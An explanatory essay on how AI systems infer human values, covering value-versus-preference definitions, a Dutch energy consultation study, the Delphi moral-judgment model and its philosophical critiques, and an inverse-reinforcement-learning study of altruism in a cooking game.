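# Values inferred by AI systems: their ethical status and their fit with cultural and individual norms

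## What it means to infer a value, and what would make its use legitimate

Value inference is the attempt to work out, from what people do and say, what they treat as important. Computers now do much of this work. If a household buys solar panels, for example, a program that processes the purchase record may infer that the household cares about the environment. That could be right, but the owners may equally have wanted a lower electricity bill, or both, or neither, as Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. The difference matters once somebody acts on the inference, because a council that thinks its residents care about sustainability may well design a different subsidy from one that thinks they want to save money.

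Artificial intelligence (AI) systems infer values in many settings. Researchers have trained them on crowd judgments of right and wrong, on how people play games and on answers to national surveys. Social media companies rank posts by what users click. Some doctors and ethicists hope to predict what an unconscious patient would have chosen, and chatbots can build a profile of the person they are talking to. In all these settings, people can dispute whether an inferred value has any ethical authority, and whether it is legitimate to adjust such values to the beliefs of a culture or a person. Both disputes depend on a few terms that much of the research leaves vague.

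### Values, preferences, norms and beliefs

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. He lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together and values on opposite sides conflict. Someone intent on personal success, for example, will often neglect people who need help. Schwartz holds that people in all cultures recognise the ten values but that individuals rank them differently. An AI system therefore usually has to infer a ranking or a set of weights.

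A preference is narrower than a value. It ranks one option above another, and it may or may not express a value. Passers-by can see that the owner of the solar panels prefers having them, but they can't see the value behind that preference. Much AI research treats the two as interchangeable. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Typically, a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the choice counts as evidence of what humans value. The percentages are rough because the readers agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. They also built their sample from the citations of four papers in the tradition of training models on human preferences,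 which probably raises the 82% figure.

Norms are shared rules about what a group expects or permits. Schwartz distinguishes them from values because norms usually concern specific actions or situations, whereas a value applies across many. Behaviour that follows a norm is poor evidence of a value. For example, a homeowner may keep solar panels off the street side of an old house because the neighbours expect it, without caring about tradition.

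In the ordinary sense, a belief is whatever a person takes to be true, and Schwartz counts values themselves as beliefs, though ones closely tied to emotion. It helps here to separate factual beliefs from values, since two people can share a value and disagree about what serves it. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of two people who both want what is good for their community but disagree about a polluting factory. One defends it because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it because it damages the environment. A program that had only their votes might well infer that they hold opposite values. Tzeng and Dignum regard Schwartz's theory as a good starting point, but they warn that it may overstate how universal values are, and that its ten values are too abstract to link directly to behaviour.

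### From behaviour to a shared ranking

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides value inference into three steps: identifying the values relevant to a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and aggregating the individual rankings into one for the group. Its running example is an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, in which citizens, healthcare providers, transit authorities and small businesses debate and vote on proposals.

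Identifying the relevant values matters because a value missing from the list cannot appear in anyone's profile later. General lists such as Schwartz's do not specify which values are relevant to a particular decision, such as one about curfews. Context can also change how a person ranks values. Someone who normally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. People may also use the same word for different values. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "fairness" can refer to balanced give and take or to an equal distribution of work.

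Researchers have traditionally estimated people's values from questionnaires or observed choices. The 2024 study behind the solar-panel example also uses the reasons people give for their choices. Its data come from a consultation on energy policy for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, held in April and May 2020, in which 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options. Participants could also write down why they had supported an option, and 876 did so at least once. If a participant gives points to a policy that analysts have linked to sustainability but writes only about cost, a method based on choices alone will record sustainability. Liscio and colleagues compared five methods, three of which combine choices with written reasons and give priority to the reasons when the two conflict. Estimates were closer to the judgment of human evaluators when a method dealt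 with such conflicts explicitly.

Liscio and colleagues give priority to written reasons because of a premise they take from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, that to value something is, in part, to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do. If people have deliberated about their values, those values should appear in the reasons they give. The premise covers deliberate choices, so the method could infer the wrong values for someone who chose on intuition and found a reason afterwards. Liscio and colleagues say they do not aim to model moral decisions made that way.

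Others are more confident that choices alone can reveal values. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of social preferences, presents a model that recovers the values behind a choice from the choice itself and measures the uncertainty. The disagreement may partly reflect the kinds of choices studied. Research on social preferences commonly uses games with set payoffs, so the experimenter knows what each option gives to whom, which isn't known in the same way for a choice about solar panels.

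Finally, aggregating values requires a rule, and choosing one is an ethical decision because the rule may favour the majority or protect those who disagree most with the result. A single ranking may also represent nobody in particular. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, therefore allow a population to split into several groups, each with its own agreement, and let each person limit how far the agreement may depart from their own position. They also record separately how much weight a person gives to a value and how well that person thinks each option serves it.

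Their example of four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing shows why the separation is useful. The friends rate both options for safety from 1 to 7. One gives the private car a 7 and another gives it a 1, although both attach some importance to safety. The other two both give the private car a 3, but one gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the other a weight of 0.3. A record listing only "cares about safety" for each friend would omit these differences.

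When developers fine-tune a language model (the kind of program that powers chatbots) on human feedback, they implicitly aggregate the values and preferences of many people, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) observes.

### Amber

The COVID-19 consultation has an imaginary participant, Amber, whose estimated values differ noticeably from those attributed to society as a whole. Liscio and colleagues list three errors that could explain the difference:

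- The list of values has no proper place for what Amber cares about, which is a fault of identification.
- The software has misinterpreted her behaviour, which is a fault of estimation. She may, for instance, have voted for a proposal for reasons the program did not detect.
- Amber disputes that she differs from society at all. In that case the method of aggregation needs another look.

In their scheme, a software agent helps Amber find out which of these has happened. It can ask why she voted for a particular proposal, which is easier to answer than a general question about her values, and it can show her which values the program extracted from her arguments. Amber may then raise the matter with other participants, who might extend the list of values, improve the language software for speakers of a minority language, or change the aggregation rule. Liscio and colleagues want the people affected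 to take part in any such change and say it should not be fully automatic.

There may also be no error. Amber's values may just be unusual, and the scheme allows them to stay that way.

### What "bringing into line" can mean

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that researchers often use the term "value alignment" loosely. Talk of bringing inferred values into line with a culture or a person is also imprecise, because it can mean changing the record of those values, the machine's conduct or the people themselves.

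Correcting the record means making the inference more accurate. In the Dutch consultation, this would mean going back to participants whose choices conflict with their reasons. Some will report that the software misread them, and others may find a real inconsistency and want to explain it or change their answer. Since nobody can question everyone, the 2024 study proposes starting with the people whose choices and reasons give the most different results. In a test that used existing annotations instead of live answers, this order did about as well as standard techniques.

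An accurate record of a user's values does not settle whether a system should adapt its conduct to them. A chatbot may have correct information that a user holds traditional views on marriage, but it may still be unclear whether it should give advice from within those views. Another question is whom the system should adapt to. Tzeng and Dignum distinguish alignment with an individual's priorities from the shaping of collective behaviour and social norms. Amber's case suggests that the two could easily diverge, since rules that suit the society around her may not suit her.

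People's values may also move towards what the system inferred, even if nobody intends this. McKinlay and colleagues note that autonomous systems may shape the development of human values as well as serve them. Ordinary circumstances already do this. According to Schwartz, people usually give more importance to values they can easily pursue and less to those they cannot, so employees whose jobs allow them freedom of choice come to care more about self-direction and less about conformity. Security and power are exceptions, and matter more to people who lack them. People could likewise adapt their values to a system that rewards some kinds of behaviour and obstructs others.

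A small experiment shows how hard it can be to separate correction from influence. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) analysed 79 chat logs from 18 volunteers, most of them young, using a language model to produce a separate profile of Schwartz's ten values for each relationship. Before seeing any results, the volunteers were asked whether they showed more of a given value towards one contact than another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system on the direction of the difference in 71.2% of cases. The questions covered only the largest differences the system had found for each person, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on smaller ones.

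Some volunteers revised their view of themselves after looking at their profiles. They may have learned something true, or they may have deferred to a chart, and it is impossible to tell which from the revision alone. If the system had then acted on the revised answers, it would have been acting on values it had helped to produce.

### Legitimacy and four questions

Here, a system or institution has legitimacy when it can act on a value in a way that those affected have reason to accept. Liscio and colleagues tie the legitimacy of value inference to involving the people concerned, who should believe that the whole procedure is fair. These people must also consent to the inference and be able to dispute its results. Requiring people to believe a procedure is fair is weaker than requiring it to be fair, since they can be mistaken. Liscio and colleagues also adopt a broader notion of consent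 from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, under which permission is not enough and the action must also fit the person's values. If a machine has inferred those values, a mistake in the inference would undermine the consent too.

Four questions help to establish whether a system has this standing in a particular case.

Whether an inference about someone's values is accurate is a question about evidence, and the answer may depend on the setting. Koo and colleagues treat none of their relationship profiles as more authentic than another, so a profile drawn from a person's messages to a colleague could be accurate for that relationship and still be a bad guide to how she behaves with her mother.

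One question is whether the people concerned would endorse the inferred value, meaning that they would accept, on reflection, that it is theirs and that it should guide action. A person may accept one without the other. For example, a man may admit that his messages show a strong concern for status but wish that they did not. A person's denial that they hold a value is not conclusive, because people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions and tend to notice them when two values they cherish conflict (Schwartz, 2022).

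A value inferred by an AI system is a descriptive claim about what people treat as important. Liscio and colleagues accordingly place their method within descriptive ethics, apart from theories of how people ought to behave. This leaves open whether the inferred value gives the system a reason to act. Critics of Delphi, a model trained on crowd judgments, questioned whether such descriptions support any conclusion about what ought to be done.

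Legitimacy also depends on how acting on an inferred value affects dissenters and third parties. Dissenters belong to the group but do not share the value attributed to it. Third parties bear the consequences although the system never drew on their values, like the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân who did not take part in the consultation but will live with the energy policy. To identify either, one has to know which group the system is supposed to follow, and 91% of the papers Smart and colleagues examined did not specify one.

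## Delphi: a model trained on crowd judgments of right and wrong

Delphi is a language model that predicts how people would judge an everyday action. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put it online on 14 October 2021. Visitors typed in an action and got back a short verdict, such as "It's good" for "helping a friend" and "It's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Users began posting examples on social media almost immediately, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), and the demonstration eventually received more than four million queries.

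Delphi's makers presented it as a description of what people think. Critics objected that a model that labels actions right or wrong does more than describe. The dispute matters for every system that infers values, because it concerns whether an accurate record of people's moral views gives anyone a reason to act on those views.

### The data and the people behind them

For the original model, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues merged existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million items, and collected no new judgments (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). About 1.5 million items came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb about social conduct. The rest came from short stories with a moral and an immoral ending, social media posts marked for offensiveness, and a set of clear-cut ethical scenarios. The collection contains fewer than 1.7 million separate human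 judgments because the team produced many items by rewording others, for example by turning a statement into a question or into its opposite.

The judgments came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Social Chemistry used 137 of them, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Of the workers who wrote the short stories, 77% were white and almost all lived in the US. Much of the raw material came from Reddit, including a forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

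Jiang and colleagues started from a model that other researchers had trained on common-sense questions, because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. They then trained the model to produce a class (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "It's rude" for each situation.

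The researchers tested Delphi on 1,000 situations it had not seen, and three crowdworkers voted on whether each answer was plausible. Delphi scored 92.8%. GPT-3, a general language model of the time, scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included sample answers. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), adds a score of 79.5% for GPT-4 without sample answers. Delphi had an advantage in these comparisons because it had trained on a huge number of items in the format of the test. The score measures agreement with crowdworkers, so it would be just as high if they shared a prejudice and Delphi had learned it.

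### Errors and repairs

Delphi handled some changes of context well. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Other answers were absurd. Jiang and colleagues report that it judged "performing genocide" wrong but okay "if it creates jobs", and torturing a cat okay if others didn't see it. It judged practising the drums okay at 12:15pm and rude at 12:30pm. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* notes that it judged becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable.

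Delphi was also only partly accurate about the norms of other cultures. It classed a greeting kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, which the team counted as correct, but it classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

To measure prejudice, the team combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of these. The failures were concentrated on certain groups. For groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor or homeless people, the rate was 6.07%.

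The team tried two repairs. For the first, Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries that visitors had typed into the demonstration and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. Many of the queries concerned race, gender or other identities. Retraining cut the overall failure rate to 0.68%, although the rate rose slightly for religious groups. The second repair combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A program looked for contradictions and chose the verdict that left the fewest. According to Jiang and colleagues, this raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged queries designed to cause errors and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

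General-purpose language models have taken over Delphi's role, and people use them as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. The question of how to judge such models remains. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Most of the tests, like the one on which Delphi scored 92.8%, checked whether a model could match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios.

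### From what people judge to what is right

The philosophical objection to drawing moral conclusions from such data goes back to David Hume, who observed that premises about what is the case do not entail a conclusion about what ought to be. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the point to AI before Delphi existed. They call the mistake the naturalistic fallacy. Applied to Delphi, the argument runs as follows:

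1. The Norm Bank records what certain people judged to be right or wrong.
2. A correct prediction from it is a further fact about what such people would judge.
3. In a valid argument, the conclusion contains nothing of substance that the premises lack.
4. A statement about what people judge contains no claim about what is right.
5. Therefore no collection of such statements, however large, validly yields a conclusion about what is right.

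Kim and colleagues also put the principle in symbols. Let Nc mean that the conclusion is normative, Gc that the premises fully ground it, and Np that at least one premise is normative. The principle is then (Nc ∧ Gc) → Np. If no premise is normative, either the conclusion isn't normative or its normative part has no support. They add the second possibility because "few people tell the truth" validly implies that either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical, yet it gives no support to the claim that deception is ethical.

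According to this argument, the crowdworkers' agreement does not by itself make an action right or wrong, and a score of 100% would not change this. The argument does not show that any of Delphi's verdicts is false, and helping a friend spread fake news may well be bad.

Some relativists could object to the fourth step because they think that calling an act wrong only reports that one's society condemns it. If they are right, Delphi's data would contain moral facts. But then a person who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken about ethics by definition, and most people who find relativism attractive do not want to accept that.

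Adding the missing normative premise, that machines ought to have our values, makes the argument valid. If our values include a dislike of fake news, it then follows that machines ought to share that dislike. Kim and colleagues accept this but reject the added premise, because people do not want machines to copy everything humans do. Most people cheat a little, for example, and a machine that imitated them would cheat too. People do not even want to have all the values they observe in one another, so "our values" cannot mean every value an observer would find.

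A later version, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019), considers keeping bad behaviour out of the training data. It treats this as reasonable, but the machine's norms would then come from the principles the trainers used to choose the data, which the trainers would have to state and defend.

The objection about cheating is weaker against Delphi than against a system that copies conduct, because Delphi learned from judgments, and people who cheat on their expenses will often agree that cheating is wrong. A defender could therefore narrow the premise to "machines ought to follow our moral judgments". The main difficulty for this version is that people's moral judgments have sometimes been wrong. In an example from the 2018 paper, Pennsylvania denied Black men the vote in 1838 after a constitutional convention approved the change by 77 to 45.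 A Delphi trained on those delegates' judgments would have predicted them accurately.

Kim and colleagues also argue, in *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), that the bridging premise only moves the problem down a level, since one can ask which facts justify the claim that machines ought to imitate us. This argument works against anyone who hopes to do without ethical premises. It is less effective against someone who openly offers the bridging premise as an ethical principle, because no ethical principle follows from facts alone, including the principles Kim and colleagues prefer. The better objection is that the premise gives bad results, as in Pennsylvania.

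### Mimetic, anchored and hybrid alignment

Kim and colleagues call alignment "mimetic" when a system takes its standards from what people do or say, including their preferences and survey answers. Alignment is "anchored" when designers tie the system's conduct to something valuable in itself, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest, with the exceptions moral philosophers generally accept, such as lying to a murderer about where his victim is. "Hybrid" alignment is anchored but also uses observation.

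Their example of the mimetic kind is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn conversation from users. Some users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, Tay began replying with similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians did better, but only because those pedestrians were considerate. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. Delphi is largely mimetic in this sense, although its makers included the data on offensive posts to counter prejudice.

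The 2021 paper proposes a stricter separation between ethical principles and observation, in which a principle sets the test and observation is used only to find the facts needed to apply it. In one example, the driver of an ambulance, or the designer of a self-driving one, plans to use the siren and lights whenever they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner.

The principle is that reasons are universal. If a reason justifies an action for one agent, it justifies the same action for every agent to whom it applies. The driver must therefore be able to believe, rationally, that the plan would still work if everyone in the same position followed it. Write C(a) for "agent a can arrive sooner by using siren and lights" and A(a) for "agent a uses them". The plan passes only if the following is true:

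◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ₓ means that agent x takes the reason to justify the action. In words, the driver can rationally believe it is physically possible that every ambulance uses its siren whenever this saves time, emergency or not, while sirens still save time.

Whether that is so depends on how other motorists would react, which researchers could study. If they found that most motorists would start to ignore sirens that sounded on every trip, that would be evidence that the statement is false and the plan unethical. A mimetic system would have recorded how often ambulances use their sirens and done the same. The hybrid method uses motorists' behaviour as evidence about whether the plan can work, not their moral opinion of sirens.

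Popular opinion can still matter because it affects how people behave. In some places drivers think it wrong to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic, and in others they expect it and make room. The 2021 paper applies a principle of maximising welfare to this case. Where nobody expects the manoeuvre, it could cause an accident, so a self-driving car ought to wait. Where everyone expects it, the same principle may permit the car to pull out. The car's conduct then varies with local custom but is still determined by the welfare principle. This is a plausible model for adapting to some cultural norms, mainly those that work by coordinating people. It is less helpful when the norm is itself in dispute, such as a rule about which jobs women may do.

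The version of Delphi with ten moral rules is a hybrid in a looser sense than the scheme of Kim and colleagues, because it bases its verdicts partly on the rules and partly on its predictions of what people would judge. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, people's judgments are never a reason for a verdict.

One limitation of their method is that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit if-then rules. They suggest that researchers could extract approximate rules from a trained language model, which does not itself work this way. The result also depends on the wording of the plan, since "use the siren whenever it saves time" and "use the siren in emergencies" face different tests. They defend the way principles and facts fit together, but explicitly not their choice of principles. People with different moral outlooks would still need principles they could all accept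 as fair, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel has called for.

### When a description issues verdicts

Delphi's makers thought they could avoid much of this because they were only describing what people believe. They distinguished "people think abandoning babies is bad", which reports a belief, from "abandoning babies is bad", which is a moral claim, and they treated Delphi's output as reports of belief.

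Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a model like Delphi cannot be purely descriptive. In their view, a moral judgment by its nature prescribes how things ought to be, so a system that judges new situations is normative whatever its designers intend. Such a system also treats the average view as the correct one. When visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, the mean of their guesses was very close to the true weight. An ox has one weight that anybody can check, and Talat and colleagues consider it a category error to treat morality in the same way. They note that in parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, which a model trained there could inherit.

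They also object to the loss of debate. Moral views change because people dissent and argue, as they did over slavery and homosexuality, and this requires that people can contest a judgment and hold someone accountable for it. A crowdworker can explain and defend her own opinion. But once the model has combined it with many others and applied the result to a case she never considered, she has no control over the model's judgment, and it is unclear whether anyone else is accountable for it.

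In their 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues reply by comparing Delphi to an opinion survey. Social scientists can report that most people in a country condemn something without condemning it themselves. Claiming that everyone should accept the majority's view would require further arguments, which the team does not offer. They also reject using Delphi as a source of moral advice. They admit to some prescriptive choices, such as using the Universal Declaration as a standard when testing the model and taking steps to counter prejudices they expected to find.

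The comparison with surveys only partly holds. A survey names its population and gives percentages, whereas Delphi's output was "It's wrong", without indicating who thinks so or how many disagree. That output has the same form as the moral claim in the team's own example about babies. The team could have made the output more like a survey by having Delphi estimate what share of American crowdworkers would object, and they list such predictions among their ideas for future work.

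How people use the output also matters. In one experiment, the team used Delphi to steer a program that wrote short stories, choosing at each step the sentence that Delphi rated most acceptable. Human raters found that these stories had more positive moral implications. The predictions served as a standard for what the program should write, so Talat and colleagues are right about this use, even if a properly labeled prediction can remain a description.

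The Delphi team has the stronger argument on whether conflicting judgments can be used to build an ethical system. Talat and colleagues argue that diverse judgments are useful for describing a population but useless for building an ethical system, because the system would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that the finished principles have to be consistent, but the judgments they start from do not. Scientists routinely start with conflicting observations and work out which to discard.

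### Judgments as evidence

That answer leads to the best defence of learning from moral judgments, which the team takes from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed a procedure for ethics in which a philosopher presents many cases to many people, looks for patterns in their judgments, states the patterns as general principles and extends these to new cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he added that philosophers must sometimes revise a principle because it conflicts with judgments people cannot honestly give up, and sometimes revise a widespread judgment because it conflicts with a principle of justice. Philosophers call the result of this process reflective equilibrium.

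On this view, people's judgments are evidence about what is right, but not proof. An astronomer's readings do not entail a theory either, and some turn out to be wrong. The defence still needs a bridging premise, but only the modest one that careful moral judgments, made with knowledge of the facts and no personal stake, deserve some weight until there is reason to reject them. This premise does not require anyone to copy human conduct, so the objection about cheating does not apply. The vote in Pennsylvania is also less of a problem, because the method lets people reject a judgment that conflicts with equality, however many share it.

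People can accept the defence whether or not they believe in objective moral truths. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if such truths exist, combining many judgments might approach them, just as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If morality is a human construction, the judgments are what people construct it from. The comparison with marbles is shaky, however, because averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions, so a prejudice shared by most of the crowd would remain in the result.

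Kim and colleagues distrust moral intuition even when it comes from experts. They discuss an earlier project that trained a program on the intuitions of professional ethicists. The project was inspired by the philosopher W. D. Ross, who compared the moral convictions of thoughtful people to a natural scientist's observations. Kim and colleagues reply that checking whether experts tend to be right would require already knowing the right principles. Experts also disagree, and studies have found their intuitions to be much like everyone else's.

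This shows that intuitions are fallible, which a follower of Rawls already accepts, but it is hard to see how anyone could do without them. Readers find the ambulance example persuasive partly because they already think that sounding a siren on every trip would be an abuse, and a principle that approved of it would lose credibility.

Rawls's method gives more support to using people's moral judgments in general than to Delphi. Crowdworkers responded to short snippets of text without having to reflect, hear objections or reconsider, and the team acknowledges that Delphi completes only half of the method. When Delphi disagreed with the Universal Declaration, the team counted this as prejudice in Delphi and never as a reason to re-examine the Declaration. They were surely right in these cases, but this made the Declaration the authority rather than the crowd's judgments.

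### Asking for facts or asking for violations

If judgments are evidence, it matters what the people giving them think they are being asked. When the team changed "poor people have the right to own property" to "poor people *should* have the right" in the human rights test, Delphi's failure rate fell from 1.3% to about 0.2%. Some of its apparent prejudice may therefore have reflected the fact that poor people often lack such rights in practice.

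Balagopalan and her co-authors, in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), studied the same distinction in the labels people give to training data. Suppose a school wants to train a program to enforce a dress code that forbids short skirts. It could ask people whether each photograph shows a short skirt and let the program apply the rule, or it could show people the dress code and ask whether each outfit violates it. The two methods produced models with significantly different judgments. Models trained on factual labels found more violations, as Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* reports. The choice of labels could affect performance more than factors researchers usually worry about, such as the amount of data.

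People may notice that a skirt is technically short and still not regard the outfit as a violation, so they evidently do not treat a rule as a checklist. Collecting verdicts was therefore the right approach for Delphi, which was meant to reproduce human judgments of this kind. For the same reason, hybrid systems that combine a principle with separately gathered facts may give harsher results than the people who live under the principle would accept.

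Balagopalan and her co-authors describe the use of factual labels as a source of measurement error, which makes sense if the aim is to match how people apply the rule. But this does not settle which set of labels is right, because leniency can come from good sense or from favouritism. If teachers overlook short skirts on some pupils but not others, a model trained on their verdicts would learn the favouritism, and one trained on factual labels might treat the pupils more equally.

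### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) is the most recent restatement of Hume's argument. It applies to any method that optimises an AI system towards a fixed representation of human values, including training on people's preferences and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Spizzirri argues that behavioural data cannot determine what ought to be done. As with the solar panels, the same choice can have different motives, such as a deep commitment or a passing whim, and he holds that no amount of further data will resolve the ambiguity.

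This conflates two problems. The first is whether a choice expresses a commitment or a whim, which better evidence about the person, such as the written reasons in the Dutch energy consultation, can help answer. The second is Hume's problem, which remains even when nothing about the person is in doubt. Even if we knew for certain that the Pennsylvania delegates sincerely wanted to exclude Black voters, it would not follow that they should have done so.

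Spizzirri's more original claim is that a specification of values becomes a trap once it stops responding to the people and events it governs. He combines the gap between facts and norms with two further difficulties. The first, from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking of them can be correct. The second is that AI systems change the world in which people expressed their values. "Consent", for example, may mean something different once users grow attached to an assistant that benefits from their trust. He argues that the usual remedies for these problems undermine one another, but acknowledges that he has not proved that every fixed specification must fail.

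Jiang and colleagues call Delphi a snapshot of its training data, and they note that smoking in enclosed spaces was once normal in much of the world. A model trained at that time would have kept labeling it acceptable until somebody retrained it.

Continual updating would keep such a model current, but the new judgments would still be facts about people, and Hume argued that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. A society's values can also get worse, and a model updated to match them would get worse too. To tell improvement from decline, someone has to judge the new values by a standard other than their popularity. Spizzirri proposes building systems that develop values through continuing social interaction, but he leaves open whether this can be done.

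## Game-playing agents that learned altruism from two ethnic groups

While Delphi learned from people's moral judgments, Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to teach AI agents values from people's behavior. They recorded members of two ethnic groups playing a cooking game in which a player could sacrifice something to help a stranger, and trained a separate agent on each group's play. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), they report that each agent learned its group's level of altruism and applied it to a new task. They propose that AI systems could learn a community's values by observing it, as a child does.

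The researchers infer what players value from how they behave, and what a cultural group values from the average of its members. The proposal depends on both inferences, and both are open to doubt, even though the agents behaved roughly as the researchers had hoped.

### The soup game

The game is a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens. To earn 10 points, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it with soup and delivers it. A round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the right has to walk much further for onions than the chef on the left. The left-hand chef can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this takes time that chef could have spent making soup.

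Participants played three rounds. In the first and third, they had the easy kitchen, and their partner called for help with an exclamation mark whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second, they had the hard kitchen, and the partner left onions for only half of the participants. Participants did not know that their partner was always a bot.

The team recruited 300 US residents online, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They chose these groups because earlier research describes Latino people in the US as more inclined to put the welfare of others above personal gain. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant only in that round.

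The bot's behaviour also affected how much participants shared. Those who received help in the second round shared about twice as much in the third as they had in the first, while those who received none shared about as much as before.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is easy to state for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but much harder to state for a task such as cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with people's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Economists separately developed very similar mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices, as Rawat and Rust describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*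 (2026).

In the soup game, the method worked as follows:

1. The researchers cut the recordings of the first round into 2,958 short sequences. Each begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player drops it in the pot or on the bridge.
2. They described each moment by 18 numbers. These covered the player's position and direction, for example, and whether the other chef was holding an onion.
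3. A small neural network turned the 18 numbers into a single number, the reward. Its initial settings were arbitrary.
4. A simulated player learned, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to collect as much of this reward as it could.
5. The program compared how often the simulated player and the human players found themselves in each situation. It raised the reward for situations that were more common among the humans and lowered it for those that were less common.
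6. The simulated player then trained again on the corrected reward, and the cycle continued until its behaviour resembled that of the humans.

The correction in the fifth step is μ_D − E[μ], where μ_D is how often the humans visit a situation and E[μ] is how often the simulated player is expected to visit it.

The method also needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they tend to pick whatever brings them the most reward but sometimes pick something else. Let Q(s,a) be the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s. The probability of choosing a is then

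P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions and σ measures how noisy the choices are. When σ is close to zero, the player almost always takes the best action. When σ is very large, the player chooses almost at random.

A reward function can guide behaviour in situations that no human has demonstrated, such as a kitchen with a different layout. A program that only copied the players' moves would have little information about what to do there. In the largest published application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

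### Four agents and two tests

The team trained four agents. One learned from the Latino participants and one from the White participants. For comparison, a third learned only from onions that players had shared and a fourth only from onions they had kept.

To measure altruism, the researchers took the average reward that an agent's reward function gave to carrying an onion to the bridge and divided it by the average reward for carrying one to the pot. This ratio was highest for the agent trained on shared onions, followed by the "Latino" agent, the "White" agent, and the agent trained on kept onions. Both groups' reward functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot. The Latino function assigned a higher value than the White one to an onion lying on the bridge and to the other chef holding an onion.

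In the first test, the agents played in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino agent had the higher ratio in all six.

The second test, "Keep or Donate", replaced onions with money. The agent starts with 5 units and another party with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units to expenses at every step, and both occasionally receive income, of which the agent gets much more. At each of 100 steps, the agent either keeps its money or gives 1 unit away. The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent, even when the researchers varied the length of the game and the expenses.

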